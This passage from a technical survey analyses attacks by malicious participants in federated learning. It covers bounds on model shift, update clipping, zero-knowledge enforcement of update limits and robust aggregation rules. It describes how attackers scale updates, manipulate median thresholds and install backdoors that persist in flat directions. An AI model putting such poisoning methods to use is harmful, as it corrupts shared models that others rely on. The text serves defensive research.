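Differences between honest models are harder to deal with. In the earlier four-participant example, the benign models average (3, 2), and the fourth participant would return (7, 2) if it were honest. If it adds a small perturbation of (0.4, 0) and sends (7.4, 2), the average of all four models becomes (4.1, 2). The squared distance between that average and the attacker's model is 3.3² = 10.89. The mean perturbation is 0.1, so the published limit is 0.01 × 13 = 0.13. Using q instead raises the limit to only 0.52, and using the attacker's full perturbation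 of 0.4 raises it to only 2.08. Almost all of the distance comes from the participant's unusual data, which none of these measures includes.

A bound that allows for this needs a second term. Let H be the typical distance (the root of the mean square) between the attackers' honest models and the honest-behaviour average. By the triangle inequality,

typical distance of attackers from the average ≤ H + √(1 + N/A) × q ≤ H + Δ.

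Here H is 3 and the perturbation has length 0.4, so the bound is 3.4, while the actual distance is 3.3. The bound is correct but not very useful to a defender, because H depends on models that the attackers never send, and the bound still limits their distance from the average instead of the shift in the average.

### Why rarer attackers must deviate more

Aristodemou and colleagues correctly conclude that fewer attackers need more effort, but the upper bound they base this on can't establish it. Their bound limits how far attackers can be from the average, while the conclusion is about how far they have to be. The basic bound implies the conclusion for the size of the perturbations, and a short proof establishes it for the distance that the paper measures.

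Deviations from an average always add up to zero. With equal weights, the benign participants' deviations therefore have to balance the attackers'. If b is the mean of the benign models, a the mean of the models that the attackers send and w the overall average, then N(b − w) + A(a − w) = 0, and so

a − w = (N/A)(w − b).

The attackers' mean model is N/A times as far from the overall average as the benign mean is, on the opposite side. The typical distance of individual attackers from the average is at least the distance of their mean. To pull the average a distance s away from the benign mean, attackers must therefore typically be at least (N/A)s from the resulting average. This bound requires no assumption about the participants' data or the perturbations, and it measures the shift from the benign-only average.

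In the four-participant example, N/A is 3, so the fourth participant's distance from the average was always three times the benign-only distance. If the honest models coincide, s is the shift, and the mean squared distance is at least (N/A)²e² whenever the shift is at least e. Equation 25 is therefore a suitable starting point for a lower bound, but not for the upper bound that the paper builds on it.

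### The experiment

Aristodemou and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes. Six participants trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 60 million parameters according to the paper. The direct measurements leave little doubt that the attack can do harm. In federated training, it halved mean predictive confidence. In a separate test without federated learning, the stronger version of the attack lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 24.4% and confidence from 0.70 to 0.22.

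The evidence for the bound is much weaker. In the effectiveness test, two participants were malicious and four benign, so the factor 3N/A + 4 was 10. The test compared two variants of the attack, called fixed and dynamic, with data divided either evenly or unevenly among the participants. Aristodemou and colleagues treated e as a constant, set to 0.2 for the dynamic variant. For the fixed variant, they set it to 0.1 with evenly divided data and 0.125 with unevenly divided data. They also drew a line at the formula's value for a confidence of 0.25, the attack's target. Early in training the curves were above this line, which they took as a sign that a defence might detect the attackers at that stage.

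However, they describe the curves as plots of equation 17, which is the bound itself. Because e and the factor of 10 are held constant, only the confidence can change from round to round. The line is at 10e²/0.25, which is 1.6 for e = 0.2, so a curve is above it whenever confidence is below 0.25. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a confidence of 0.1. The formula gives 4 for that model, 2.5 times the height of the line, even if the attackers have done nothing. High values early in training may therefore reflect only the model's low confidence. They are not evidence that the attackers' models are unusually far from the others, which is what a distance-based defence would look for.

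For the same reason, the curves can't confirm or refute the inequality. Testing it would require comparing the attackers' actual distances from the global model in each round with the limit. The chosen values of e make it doubtful that the limit would hold. With e = 0.2, the squared distance would have to stay below 0.4. But in a model with 60 million parameters, a participant whose parameters each differ from the average by 0.0001 has a squared distance of 0.6. Honest participants training on different images could easily differ by that much.

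The formula divides by A, so it is undefined for the run without attackers, where A is zero. For that run, Aristodemou and colleagues kept the same numbers of benign and malicious participants in the formula and assumed a very small e, which is why the effectiveness came out very low.

Another difficulty is that the data were divided unevenly, with participants holding between 2,500 and 15,000 training images. If the server weighted models by data size, two attackers could have held between 15% and 50% of the total weight, depending on which two they were. The factor of 10 would be the same in every case, because N/A depends only on the number of participants, not on how much data they hold.

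The choice of e also largely determines which variant appears more effective. With evenly divided data and equal confidence, the dynamic variant's curve is four times as high as the fixed variant's because 0.2² is four times 0.1². With unevenly divided data, the dynamic variant still scores higher under the formula. But when Aristodemou and colleagues compared the two variants directly on that data, using confidence, accuracy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability), the fixed variant had more impact on the global model.

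## What does limiting the size of each update guarantee?

The basic bound, αΔ, is useful only when Δ is finite, and the commonest way to make it finite is clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a threshold, C, to that length without changing its direction:

clipped update = update × min(1, C / length of the update).

For example, if C = 5, the update (6, 8) has length 10 and is scaled down to (3, 4), while (1, 2) is unchanged. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) distinguishes this from clipping by value, which caps each entry separately and can therefore change an update's direction.

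### From a threshold to a bound

After clipping, the update that an attacker sends is at most C long. The update it would have sent if honest would also have been at most C long. Two such vectors are at most 2C apart, so Δ = 2C and

shift ≤ 2αC.

Attackers reach this limit if their honest updates would all have been the same vector of length C and they send its negative instead. If their honest updates would all have had a shorter length h, the limit falls to α(C + h).

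With clipping, the attackers' mean and the benign mean each have norm at most C, so the distance from the benign-only average is also at most 2αC, with no extra term for heterogeneity. The same bound holds when attackers exaggerate their data sizes, provided α is the total weight they end up with, which clipping does not limit.

The bound limits the difference between two averages of *clipped* updates, so it doesn't include any harm that clipping does to honest updates. That harm can be considerable if C is low.

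### When can attackers reverse a step?

Whether a shift of 2αC is large depends on how far the model would have moved without the attack. Let m be the length of the benign participants' average update after clipping. If every attacker sends an update of length C in the opposite direction, the new average has a component of (1 − α)m in the benign direction and αC against it. The attackers win when αC > (1 − α)m, which rearranges to

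α > m/(m + C).

The model then moves opposite to the direction the benign participants wanted. If all benign updates are identical and have length C, then m = C and a reversal takes more than half of the weight. If m is a tenth of C, a reversal takes just over 9% of the weight.

The table applies both formulas to 100 participants with C = 1.

| Attackers | Maximum shift (2αC) | Longest benign average they can cancel |
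|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.111 |

Li and colleagues derive the equivalent condition for an average without clipping. With N benign and A malicious participants, the attackers can reverse the benign average only if their updates are more than N/A times as long as that average. Clipping limits their updates to at most C/m times the length of the benign average, which gives the condition above.

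One reason m can be far below C is that participants' data differ, so their updates point in different directions and partly cancel, even if each one is long. Suppose 90 benign participants all send updates of length C. If the average cosine between pairs of updates is 0.1, their mean has length 0.33C, and attackers need about 25% of the weight to reverse it. If the updates are perpendicular on average, the mean has length 0.105C, and attackers need only about 9.5%.

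The other reason is that training may be nearly finished. Near the best compromise between the participants' data, the benign average approaches zero because the model can barely improve for the group as a whole. Individual updates can stay long, since each participant's data may still pull the model in its own direction. The ratio m/C can therefore approach zero even if the server keeps adjusting C to the typical length of an update. A tiny malicious share can then reverse a step, although it still shifts the average by at most 2αC in that round.

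Li and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 15 benign and five malicious participants. With those numbers, the malicious updates had to be more than three times as long as the benign mean to reverse a plain average, and the attackers made them a hundred times as long. One rule they tested sorts updates into two groups by direction and averages the larger group. With evenly mixed data, its accuracy under attack was 10%, no better than guessing, but clipping the updates first raised this to 78.4%, close to the 79.7% without an attack. When participants held very different data, clipping raised accuracy from 10% to only 31.2%, compared with 62.5% without an attack. The grouping step also affects these results, so they don't test the reversal condition on its own.

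### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold C reduces the shift that malicious participants can cause, but a low threshold also distorts honest updates. Suppose two honest participants send (4, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (2, 0.5). With C = 1, the first update shrinks to (1, 0) and the average becomes (0.5, 0.5). The first participant loses most of its influence, and the model moves in a different direction.

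Lowering the threshold C also stops helping once C is below the length of every honest update, because clipping then shortens all of them to length C. Halving C then halves the honest average along with the attackers' updates, so the share of attackers needed to reverse the average stays the same and training gets slower.

*RoFL* includes experiments with several thresholds on two tasks: recognising digits, with 30 participants per round, and classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40. The attackers tried to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs they choose. Without a limit, one attacker in a single round could do this by making its update 30 times as long for the digits or 100 times as long for the photographs. Limits of 4 and 5 respectively stopped these one-round attacks. Stopping an attacker who took part in every round required a lower limit on the digit task:

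| Task | Slowed honest training | Stopped the attack with hardly any loss of accuracy | Too loose | Range of the median-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.24–0.86 |
| Photographs | 1.0 | 5.0 | 30 | 1.96–2.81 |

These results are for backdoors on common kinds of input; some on rare inputs survive clipping.

Suitable limits differ between tasks because the length of an honest update depends on the model, the training settings and the data. This length also tends to fall as training converges, so a fixed limit gives attackers more relative influence later. *RoFL* therefore recommends setting the limit to a multiple of the median update length in the current round. A limit at the median would exclude about half the updates, so the experiments used 1.5 times the median. This limit stopped the attacks in the table without slowing training.

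The median resists extreme values better than the mean, but it is safe only if most participants are honest. Suppose three honest updates have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and two attackers send updates of length 1,000. The median is 3, which is the length of an honest update. With a third attacker, the median becomes 501.5, halfway between 3 and 1,000, and clipping no longer protects the average.

A minority of attackers can move the median within the range of honest lengths. Attackers who make up a share α of participants can raise it to the 0.5/(1 − α) quantile of honest lengths by sending very long updates. This is about the 56th percentile when 10% of participants are malicious and the 83rd when 40% are. The threshold C in the bound 2αC can therefore also rise with α.

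Li and colleagues set the threshold at the median of all update lengths recorded since training began. A single round with too many attackers has less effect on this longer record, but the threshold falls slowly when honest updates become shorter, because the record still includes the long updates from early in training.

A server with its own trustworthy data does not have to rely on most participants being honest. *PRoVeFL* (2026) includes a method that rescales each update to the length of a trusted reference update. The method also gives more weight to updates whose direction agrees with the reference, and none to those that point against it. It relies instead on the server's data resembling the participants' data. If they differ, useful honest updates may get little or no weight.

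### Enforcing a limit on updates the server can't see

Clipping is easy if the server can see each update. But individual updates can reveal the data behind them, so secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum. In a simple version, two participants agree on a secret random vector. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Each message looks random, but the vector cancels in the sum.

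The server then can't measure any single update. It could clip the sum, but if one very large malicious update dominates the sum, the clipped sum still points in the attacker's chosen direction. The server could also ask participants to clip their own updates, but malicious participants can ignore the request.

*RoFL* solves this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Honest participants clip their own updates, and each participant must prove that its hidden update is short enough:

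1. The participant sends a cryptographic commitment to each entry of its update. A commitment hides a number but prevents the sender from changing it later. The server can combine commitments to different numbers into a commitment to their sum.
2. To limit the largest entry, the participant proves that every committed number lies in the permitted range.
3. To limit the Euclidean length, it also commits to the square of each entry, proves that the squares are correct, and proves that they add up to less than C².
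4. The server checks the proofs, discards updates that fail, and recovers only the sum of the rest.

The third step still needs the range proofs from the second because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around to zero after a very large number, like a car's odometer. Without a limit on each entry, an enormous update could appear to have a small sum of squares.

A limit on the largest entry of an update tightly bounds how far any one parameter can shift, but only loosely bounds how far the whole model can shift in Euclidean distance. If every entry of an update to a model with 262,144 parameters is at most B in absolute value, the update's Euclidean length can still reach 512B, because 512 is the square root of 262,144.

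### What the proofs cost

Proving that an update with about 262,000 parameters met the Euclidean limit took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one. The server needed about 20 seconds to check each participant's proof. Each participant sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without cryptography. In full training runs with 48 participants and a network of 273,000 parameters, the estimated time per round rose from 21 seconds under ordinary secure aggregation to 2,250 seconds.

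*RoFL* offers two ways to reduce the time per round. The first is to compress the updates, which cut the time to 208 seconds but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%. The second is for the server to check a random selection of entries after participants have committed to their updates. This works only for limits on the largest entry, and it took 131 seconds per round with 85% accuracy.

However, random checking weakens the guarantee. The experiments allow a one-in-100-million chance of missing an attack, on the assumption that a successful attack needs at least 0.5% of the entries to exceed the limit. By a rough calculation, checking about 3,700 entries is enough for a model of any size. But if only one entry in 262,000 is over the limit, this check misses it almost 99% of the time, and that entry could be very large. With random checking, the bound 2αC therefore holds only under the assumption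 about how many entries an attacker must change.

*RoFL*'s experiments also show that a limit on each update is not enough when there are many attackers. With the threshold at 1.5 times the median, two attackers among 30 participants had almost no success on the digit task, but eight made the backdoor work on more than half of the target images. On the photographs, two attackers among 40 had little success, but 20 again made the backdoor work on more than half. The bound on the shift also rises with the number of attackers, from 0.13C for two among 30 to 0.53C for eight.

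Attackers who followed the protocol but trained on false data reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of attackers who wrote their own updates. Clipping removed much of the advantage of writing an update directly, but it could not remove the influence that any participant has through its data.

### Newer systems

In *RoFL*, a participant whose masks fail to cancel can force the server to abandon the round and start again with other participants, which keeps the model safe but prevents training from progressing. Ma and colleagues avoid this with Armadillo, a system in which a small committee of participants helps the server remove faulty contributions and finish the sum. Armadillo needs three exchanges of messages. In simulations with 1,000 participants, it took 37 to 55 seconds, while the closest earlier system with the same guarantee took at least 203 to 341 seconds. Ma and colleagues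 designed it for small models and tested updates with up to about 16,000 entries.

Other work has tried to make the proofs faster. Lu and Lu (2025) report in *LZKSA* that proving a limit on an update's largest entry took 0.02 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 94 seconds for *RoFL*. But Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026) found in *TAPAS* that *LZKSA*'s protocol provides neither zero-knowledge nor soundness, the property that a participant can't prove a false statement. Without soundness, an update that exceeds the limit might pass the check, so the reported time isn't evidence that the limit can be enforced that quickly.

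Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou's own system uses two servers. One receives the encrypted updates and the other the short keys, and only the sum of the keys passes between them. With 262,144 parameters and 100 participants, each participant needed 0.79 seconds of computation, compared with 13.8 seconds for Elsa and 73.4 for Prio, two earlier two-server systems. The system relies on the extra assumption that the servers don't collude, because together they could decrypt individual updates. *RoFL* reports that organisations have struggled to set up servers that can be trusted not to collude, even with an outside non-profit running one of them.

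The faster proofs in *TAPAS* may also let a malicious participant pass the check with an update somewhat longer than the stated limit. If the proof guarantees only that updates are at most s times the limit, the maximum shift rises from 2αC to (1 + s)αC. An alternative version exactly enforces a limit on an update's largest entry, but its cryptographic operations require more computation.

*zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) removes the central server. Participants check one another's proofs and decrypt the total together, which requires an honest majority. Since the encrypted number and the proof are separate, the protocol has to guarantee that both refer to the same number; otherwise a valid proof would not limit what enters the sum. The checks add about 0.15 seconds per round for 100 participants, but each encryption holds a single number, so this figure doesn't apply directly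 to a model with millions of parameters.

In *RoFL*'s median method, participants tell the server how long their updates are. *SLVR* (2025) instead calculates the lengths, their median and the resulting limit on update length through secure computation, in which several parties work on data that none of them can see. This prevents attackers from misreporting the length of their updates, though they can still influence the median by sending longer or shorter ones.

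Several systems combine a length limit with other checks. *ByzSFL* (2025) treats length limits as simple input validation and requires more for Byzantine robustness, namely learning an accurate model despite a bounded number of malicious participants. The reversal condition shows why a length limit can fall short of that standard. Private filtering can be very slow. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a private version of FLAME took 14,840 seconds for one round with 32 participants. The paper's faster method compares compressed versions of the updates, then clips the ones that remain, since compression can let some malicious updates through.

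*WhiteCloak* (Lu, Cui and Lu, 2026) addresses participants who break the limit, get caught and return under a new anonymous identity. It lets participants prove that they are not on a blacklist without revealing who they are. On a text-prediction task, this added 1.77 seconds, or 0.34% of the underlying system's total time. Blacklisting can remove attackers who repeatedly send oversized updates, but those who stay within the limit pass the check and can still shift the average by up to 2αC.

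## How does the shift build up over many rounds?

Clipping limits the shift to 2αC in one round, but attackers who stay within that limit can push the model again in every later round. Each round starts from the model that the previous one produced, so a shift also changes the starting point for honest participants' training. Their training may undo the shift, leave it unchanged or enlarge it, depending on the shape of the loss, the function that measures the model's error on the training data.

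### When honest training pulls the model back

The simplest case is a quadratic loss. With one parameter w, it is (μ/2)(w − w*)², where w* is the best value and the curvature μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from w*. The gradient is μ(w − w*), so the pull towards w* grows in proportion to the distance from it.

Suppose every participant's loss has curvature μ in all directions, though the losses may have different minima. In each round, every participant sends one gradient, and the server subtracts γ times the average gradient from the model, where γ is the step size. If each attacker changes its gradient by at most Δ, the average is wrong by at most αΔ, which shifts the model by at most γαΔ in that round.

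Now compare this run with one in which everybody is honest. An honest step takes a model a fraction γμ of the way to the bottom of the average loss. Applied to both runs, it multiplies the distance between them by 1 − γμ, as long as γμ is at most 1. If sₜ is the shift after t rounds, then

sₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − γμ)sₜ + γαΔ.

Both runs start from the same model, so s₀ = 0. Adding up what remains of each round's push gives a geometric series:

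s_T ≤ γαΔ[1 + (1 − γμ) + … + (1 − γμ)^(T−1)] = (αΔ/μ)[1 − (1 − γμ)^T].

However long training runs, the shift never exceeds αΔ/μ. Attackers approach this limit by pushing at full strength in the same direction every round. This limit is an error floor because, at that distance, the honest participants' pull, μ × αΔ/μ, equals the attackers' push of αΔ.

For example, if α = 0.05, Δ = 1, μ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, one round shifts the model by at most 0.025, and the limit over many rounds is 0.5, which is 20 times as large.

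| Rounds | Maximum shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 |
| 14 | 0.256 |
| 45 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.497 |

The limit doesn't depend on the step size γ. Reducing γ to 0.1 cuts the first round's shift to 0.005, but it also weakens the honest participants' correction by the same factor. The attackers then need 69 rounds instead of 14 to get halfway to the limit, which is still 0.5. A flatter loss is worse for the defender, since halving the curvature μ doubles the limit.

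### One attack or many

If the attackers act in only one round, the same recursion describes the recovery. After k honest rounds, a shift of 0.025 shrinks to 0.025 × 0.95^k. Half of it is gone after 14 rounds and 90% after 45.

If attackers take part in every tenth round, the shift falls between the two cases. It is at most 0.025/(1 − 0.95¹⁰), or about 0.062, just after each attack, and falls to about 0.037 before the next one. The bound for a system that samples its participants therefore depends heavily on how often it selects attackers.

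Real models have many parameters, and the curvature differs between directions. With γ = 0.5, a shift along a direction with curvature 0.1 halves in 14 rounds. Halving takes nearly 1,400 rounds along a direction with curvature 0.001, and along a flat direction the shift never shrinks. The smallest curvature therefore determines the limit αΔ/μ, and a single flat direction makes the limit infinite.

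### When nothing pulls it back

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, worked out how quickly two training runs can separate when their data differs in one example. They wanted to know how much a trained model depends on any one training example. They weren't studying attackers, but the attackers' push can take the place of that example in the argument.

Their analysis distinguishes losses by shape. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes by at most L for each unit of distance. It is convex if it never curves downwards, and strongly convex if its curvature is at least some μ > 0 everywhere. The convex cases in the table also assume smoothness and a small enough step size γ (γ ≤ 1/L suffices). The last column uses γαΔ = 0.025, γμ = 0.05, γL = 0.05 and T = 100.

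| Loss | Largest growth factor per round | Bound on the shift after T rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1 − γμ | (αΔ/μ)(1 − (1 − γμ)^T) | 0.497 |
| Convex | 1 | γαΔT | 2.5 |
| Smooth only | 1 + γL | γαΔ × ((1 + γL)^T − 1)/(γL) | 65 |

In the bottom row, the bound after 100 rounds is about 2,600 times the one-round shift. The curvature is the same size as in the top row, but it can now be downward. On a hilltop with this curvature, two nearby models move apart and the gap between them grows by a factor of 1 + γL each round, so smoothness alone can't give a smaller factor.

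Boudou and colleagues find the same pattern when the server uses a robust rule. In their bounds on sensitivity to one training example, the part due to Byzantine participants grows in proportion to the number of rounds for convex losses and stays constant for strongly convex ones.

The exponential bound can't apply for ever if updates have a maximum length. Hardt and colleagues' recursion includes this case too: if no update is longer than C, two runs can separate by at most 2C per round. With clipping, the shift after T rounds is therefore at most

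2αC + 2C(T − 1).

The malicious share appears only in the first term. Once the two models differ, honest participants may send different updates in the two runs, and these differences can add far more to the shift than the attackers do directly.

In the example, suppose no gradient is longer than 0.5. This is consistent with Δ = 1 and makes every update at most 0.25 long. The clipping bound after 100 rounds is then 49.5. Using whichever bound is smaller in each round lowers this to about 29. But the honest model can move at most 25 from its starting point in those 100 rounds, so a guarantee that the attacked model is within 29 of it is very weak.

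### How far do neural networks separate?

A neural network's loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so only the bottom row of the table applies. Experiments suggest that this row greatly overstates the growth of the shift, although small early changes have lasting effects.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, copied it partway through, and changed one copy slightly. They then finished training both copies on the same examples in the same order, so any later difference came from that change. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to separate solutions, meaning that the loss along the straight line between them rose well above its value at either end. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found that a perturbation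 of size 10⁻⁷ early in training could produce networks with such a rise in loss between them, and that these networks disagreed in their predictions.

This sensitivity fell quickly. In Kwok and colleagues' experiment, the same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still separated the copies. The distance between the copies' parameters grew during training, but not exponentially.

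Networks that had already been trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones. This is encouraging for federated fine-tuning, where participants adapt an existing model. But on some tasks, language models became less stable the longer their original training had lasted.

These experiments used one-off random or training-like changes, whereas attackers can choose a direction and keep pushing the model that way. The results are evidence against treating the exponential bound as a forecast, but they don't give a smaller worst-case bound. They also show why distance from the honest run is an awkward measure of harm for neural networks. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks to similar performance, so two copies could be far apart without either performing badly.

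### Bounding the gradient instead

For this reason, theorems about neural networks usually bound the average size of the gradient along the attacked run, without comparing that run to an honest one. Boudou and colleagues explain that such proofs depend only on how accurately each step follows the downhill direction, and that smoothness is enough to turn that accuracy into progress.

Let F be the average loss that all participants would train on if honest, and let b be the error that attackers add to its gradient, so b is at most αΔ long. For a smooth loss and a step size of at most 1/L, one round gives

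new loss ≤ old loss − (γ/2)(‖gradient‖² − ‖b‖²),

where ‖ ‖ means length. The loss falls whenever the true gradient is longer than the error. Over the whole run it can't fall by more than F₀ − F_min, the gap between its starting value and its lowest possible value. Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

average ‖gradient‖² ≤ 2(F₀ − F_min)/(γT) + (αΔ)².

Longer training shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from the attackers. If F₀ − F_min = 1 and the other numbers are as before, the typical gradient length (the square root of this average) is at most 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.054 after 10,000. More rounds can't guarantee a length below αΔ = 0.05. In the quadratic case with curvature 0.1, a gradient of length 0.05 puts the model 0.5 from the minimum, which is the same limit αΔ/μ as before.

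This bound needs no minimum curvature and has no exponential term, but its guarantee is weaker. A small gradient shows only that training has nearly settled. The model may still be far from where honest training would have settled, and its loss may be high.

Recent papers bound b for particular systems. *FedLNS*, for example, gives a bound that includes a term for malicious participants who pass the screening. The bound applies to each round separately and requires the same limit on gradient length in every round considered.

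*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes that no malicious update is longer than the longest honest one. Under further assumptions, it bounds the expected error of the server's weighted average by η, which includes heterogeneity and the noise from training on small batches. If the true gradient's length g is greater than η, the sine of the angle between the expected update and the true gradient is at most η/g. With η = 0.05, the angle is below 6° when g is 0.5, but it can reach 56° when g is 0.06. Once g falls to η, the theorem no longer guarantees a direction. The guarantee is therefore strongest early in training and disappears near a minimum, where the gradient is short.

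### Why some attacks outlast the attackers

The quadratic model predicts that the effect of a single attack fades at a rate set by the curvature. Sun and colleagues made an early attempt to describe this process for neural networks in their 2021 paper, *FL-WBC*. They considered the case where every device selected after the attack is honest. The attacked run and the honest run then go through the same training from different starting points, and they studied how that training changes the difference between the two models.

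Their answer uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that gives the curvature in every direction. If Hᵢ is the Hessian for the batch of data in a device's i-th local step, then after τ local steps

remaining effect ≈ (I − γH_τ) … (I − γH₂)(I − γH₁) × effect at the start of the round,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The server averages the results over the devices. With one parameter and one local step, this is the factor 1 − γμ from the quadratic case. If the effect lies in a direction that is flat for every device's data, each product Hᵢ × effect is zero and the effect survives unchanged.

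Targeted attacks can last because moving the model along a flat direction near a minimum barely changes the loss on honest data, so honest training does little to reverse the shift. Damage that makes the model worse on ordinary examples raises that loss, so honest training can correct it.

The recursion is an estimate rather than a bound because it comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which omits terms that are negligible only when the two models are close together. Sun and colleagues tested the estimate on strong attacks, in which five of the ten devices in an attacked round were malicious. In a run on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, they measured how strongly the Hessian acted on the attack's effect. The value was 3.56 after the first attack, in round 5, and that attack's effect faded quickly. It was at most 0.07 after the nine later attacks, whose effects generally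 lasted until the next attack.

The early attack faded even though Kwok and colleagues found networks most sensitive at the start of training. These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. An early push can change which solution training reaches even if later training removes the particular mistake the attacker wanted.

### Recovery times in FL-WBC

Sun and colleagues also counted how many rounds the model needed to recover. When the attackers targeted ten images, the researchers considered the model recovered once it gave the attackers' chosen labels at a rate below its ordinary error rate. The server used one of two robust rules, a median or a trimmed mean, but all devices in the rounds between attacks were honest, so recovery depended mainly on those devices' training.

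| Server's rule | Clothing, even data | Clothing, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 rounds | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean (three settings) | 6–7 | 8–9 | 7–8 | 9 to more than 10 |

Recovery took longer when each device held only a few classes of images. Sun and colleagues suggest that such devices train only some of the parameters, which leaves more flat directions. Attacks on a single image lasted even longer. The model did not recover from them within ten rounds under either rule, perhaps because a change for one image fits into fewer directions.

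Their defence, also called FL-WBC, makes it harder for the attack's effect to persist in flat directions. During local training, honest devices add random noise to parameters whose gradients have hardly changed from one step to the next. The devices have to do this because the server can't see the Hessians. In the single-image tests, the defence removed the attack's effect within one round on evenly divided data and within five on uneven data, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

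The paper's "certified robustness guarantee" is much weaker than these results. It puts a lower bound on how far the attack's effect moves after the attack, but no limit on how large the effect is. For example, an effect that grows from (1, 0) to (3, 0) has moved by 2, which would satisfy a lower bound of 1 even though the damage has tripled. The proof also assumes that the effect's average size never falls below a certain level in any round, so it can't show that the effect disappears.

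A separate theorem shows that training with FL-WBC converges, but it assumes that each device's loss is strongly convex. This rules out directions that are flat for all of a device's data, which the defence is meant to deal with, so the evidence for FL-WBC comes from its experiments.

### Several local steps between averages

Most of the bounds so far assume one gradient step per round. In federated averaging, participants usually take several, so attackers have fewer averages to corrupt for the same amount of training. Whether this reduces the shift depends on what limits the attackers.

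In the quadratic loss example, now with γμ = 0.05 and τ = 10 local steps per round, honest training multiplies an existing shift by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, each round. If attackers can change their returned models by at most 0.5, as they could with one step, they move the average by at most 0.025 per round and the shift never exceeds 0.062. This is equivalent to attacking only every tenth round when each round has one local step.

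If the attackers can instead bias every local gradient by up to Δ, as corrupted data might, their returned models drift further from the honest ones with each local step. On a quadratic loss, this extra drift exactly offsets the faster recovery per round, so the limit is αΔ/μ for any number of local steps.

Local steps also have a cost without any attack, because honest participants with different data move towards different solutions between averages. Ma, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients*, combine this drift with the effect of faulty or malicious participants. If participants' gradients differ from the overall gradient by d on average, at most, their bound on the drift after τ steps is

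drift = d[((1 + γL)^τ − 1)/L − γτ].

The exponential growth factor appears again, but only for the steps within one round. The drift is zero when τ = 1 because averaging single gradient steps is the same as taking one step on the average loss.

Ma and colleagues fix the total number of local steps, so the number of averages falls as τ rises. Their bound on the final loss depends on the sum of the drift and the attackers' shift, divided by τ. The following example uses d = 1, γ = 0.5 and L = 0.1, with two sizes of shift per round.

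| Local steps per round (τ) | Drift | (Drift + 0.25)/τ | (Drift + 1)/τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 6.53 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The best number of local steps is four for the smaller shift and eight for the larger one. Ma and colleagues prove that their bound always has a single best number of local steps. The result assumes that the attackers' shift does not change as τ grows. If it grows in proportion to τ, dividing the shift by τ leaves a constant, and one local step is best.

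In this analysis, each participant has a probability p of returning a scaled and noisy copy of its honest model. If the scale factor is a and no model's norm exceeds Θ, scaling contributes at most p(1 − a)Θ to the shift. This is the basic bound αΔ, with α = p and Δ = (1 − a)Θ. It doesn't shrink as participants are added, but the noise term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, because the perturbations are independent.

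However, the noise term is too small. Ma and colleagues bound the expected length of the sum of M independent noise vectors by 2√M σ/π, about 0.64√M σ, where σ is the standard deviation of each entry. The correct value is about 0.80√M σ even for a model with one parameter, and about 1,000√M σ for a model with a million. Correcting this would raise the bound and could change the best number of local steps, but a best number would still exist for a fixed amount of noise.

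The theorem also assumes a convex loss and applies only while the loss is more than some ε above its minimum. The bound contains 1/ε² and becomes meaningless if the drift and the attackers' shift are too large, so its form is more informative than its numerical value.

Experiments by Ma and colleagues support that shape. They trained small neural networks on four datasets, with 50 participants and 300 local steps in total, and averaged the results over 20 runs. When every participant was reliable, accuracy fell as the number of local steps per round rose. With unreliable participants, accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of steps, and that number rose with the probability of unreliable behaviour. The data were evenly mixed, which keeps drift low, so participants with very different data would probably do best with fewer local steps per round.

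## What changes when a robust rule replaces the average?

All the bounds so far depend on how far a malicious participant's message can be from an honest one. Clipping limits that distance, but the server has to choose a threshold. Most robust rules need no limit on what attackers send. Their error depends instead on how much the honest updates differ from one another, and attackers can't push it beyond a fixed multiple of that spread if they are a minority of the participants.

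### How the rules work

Four kinds of rule appear throughout the literature:

- The trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. It sorts the n values that participants sent, discards the A largest and the A smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2A.
- The median takes the middle value for each parameter. A relative, the geometric median, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
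- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, returns one of the updates it receives. It gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its n − A nearest updates (counting itself), and picks the update with the lowest score.
- Centered clipping starts from a guess at the average. It shortens each update's difference from the guess to at most C, then adds the mean of the shortened differences to the guess.

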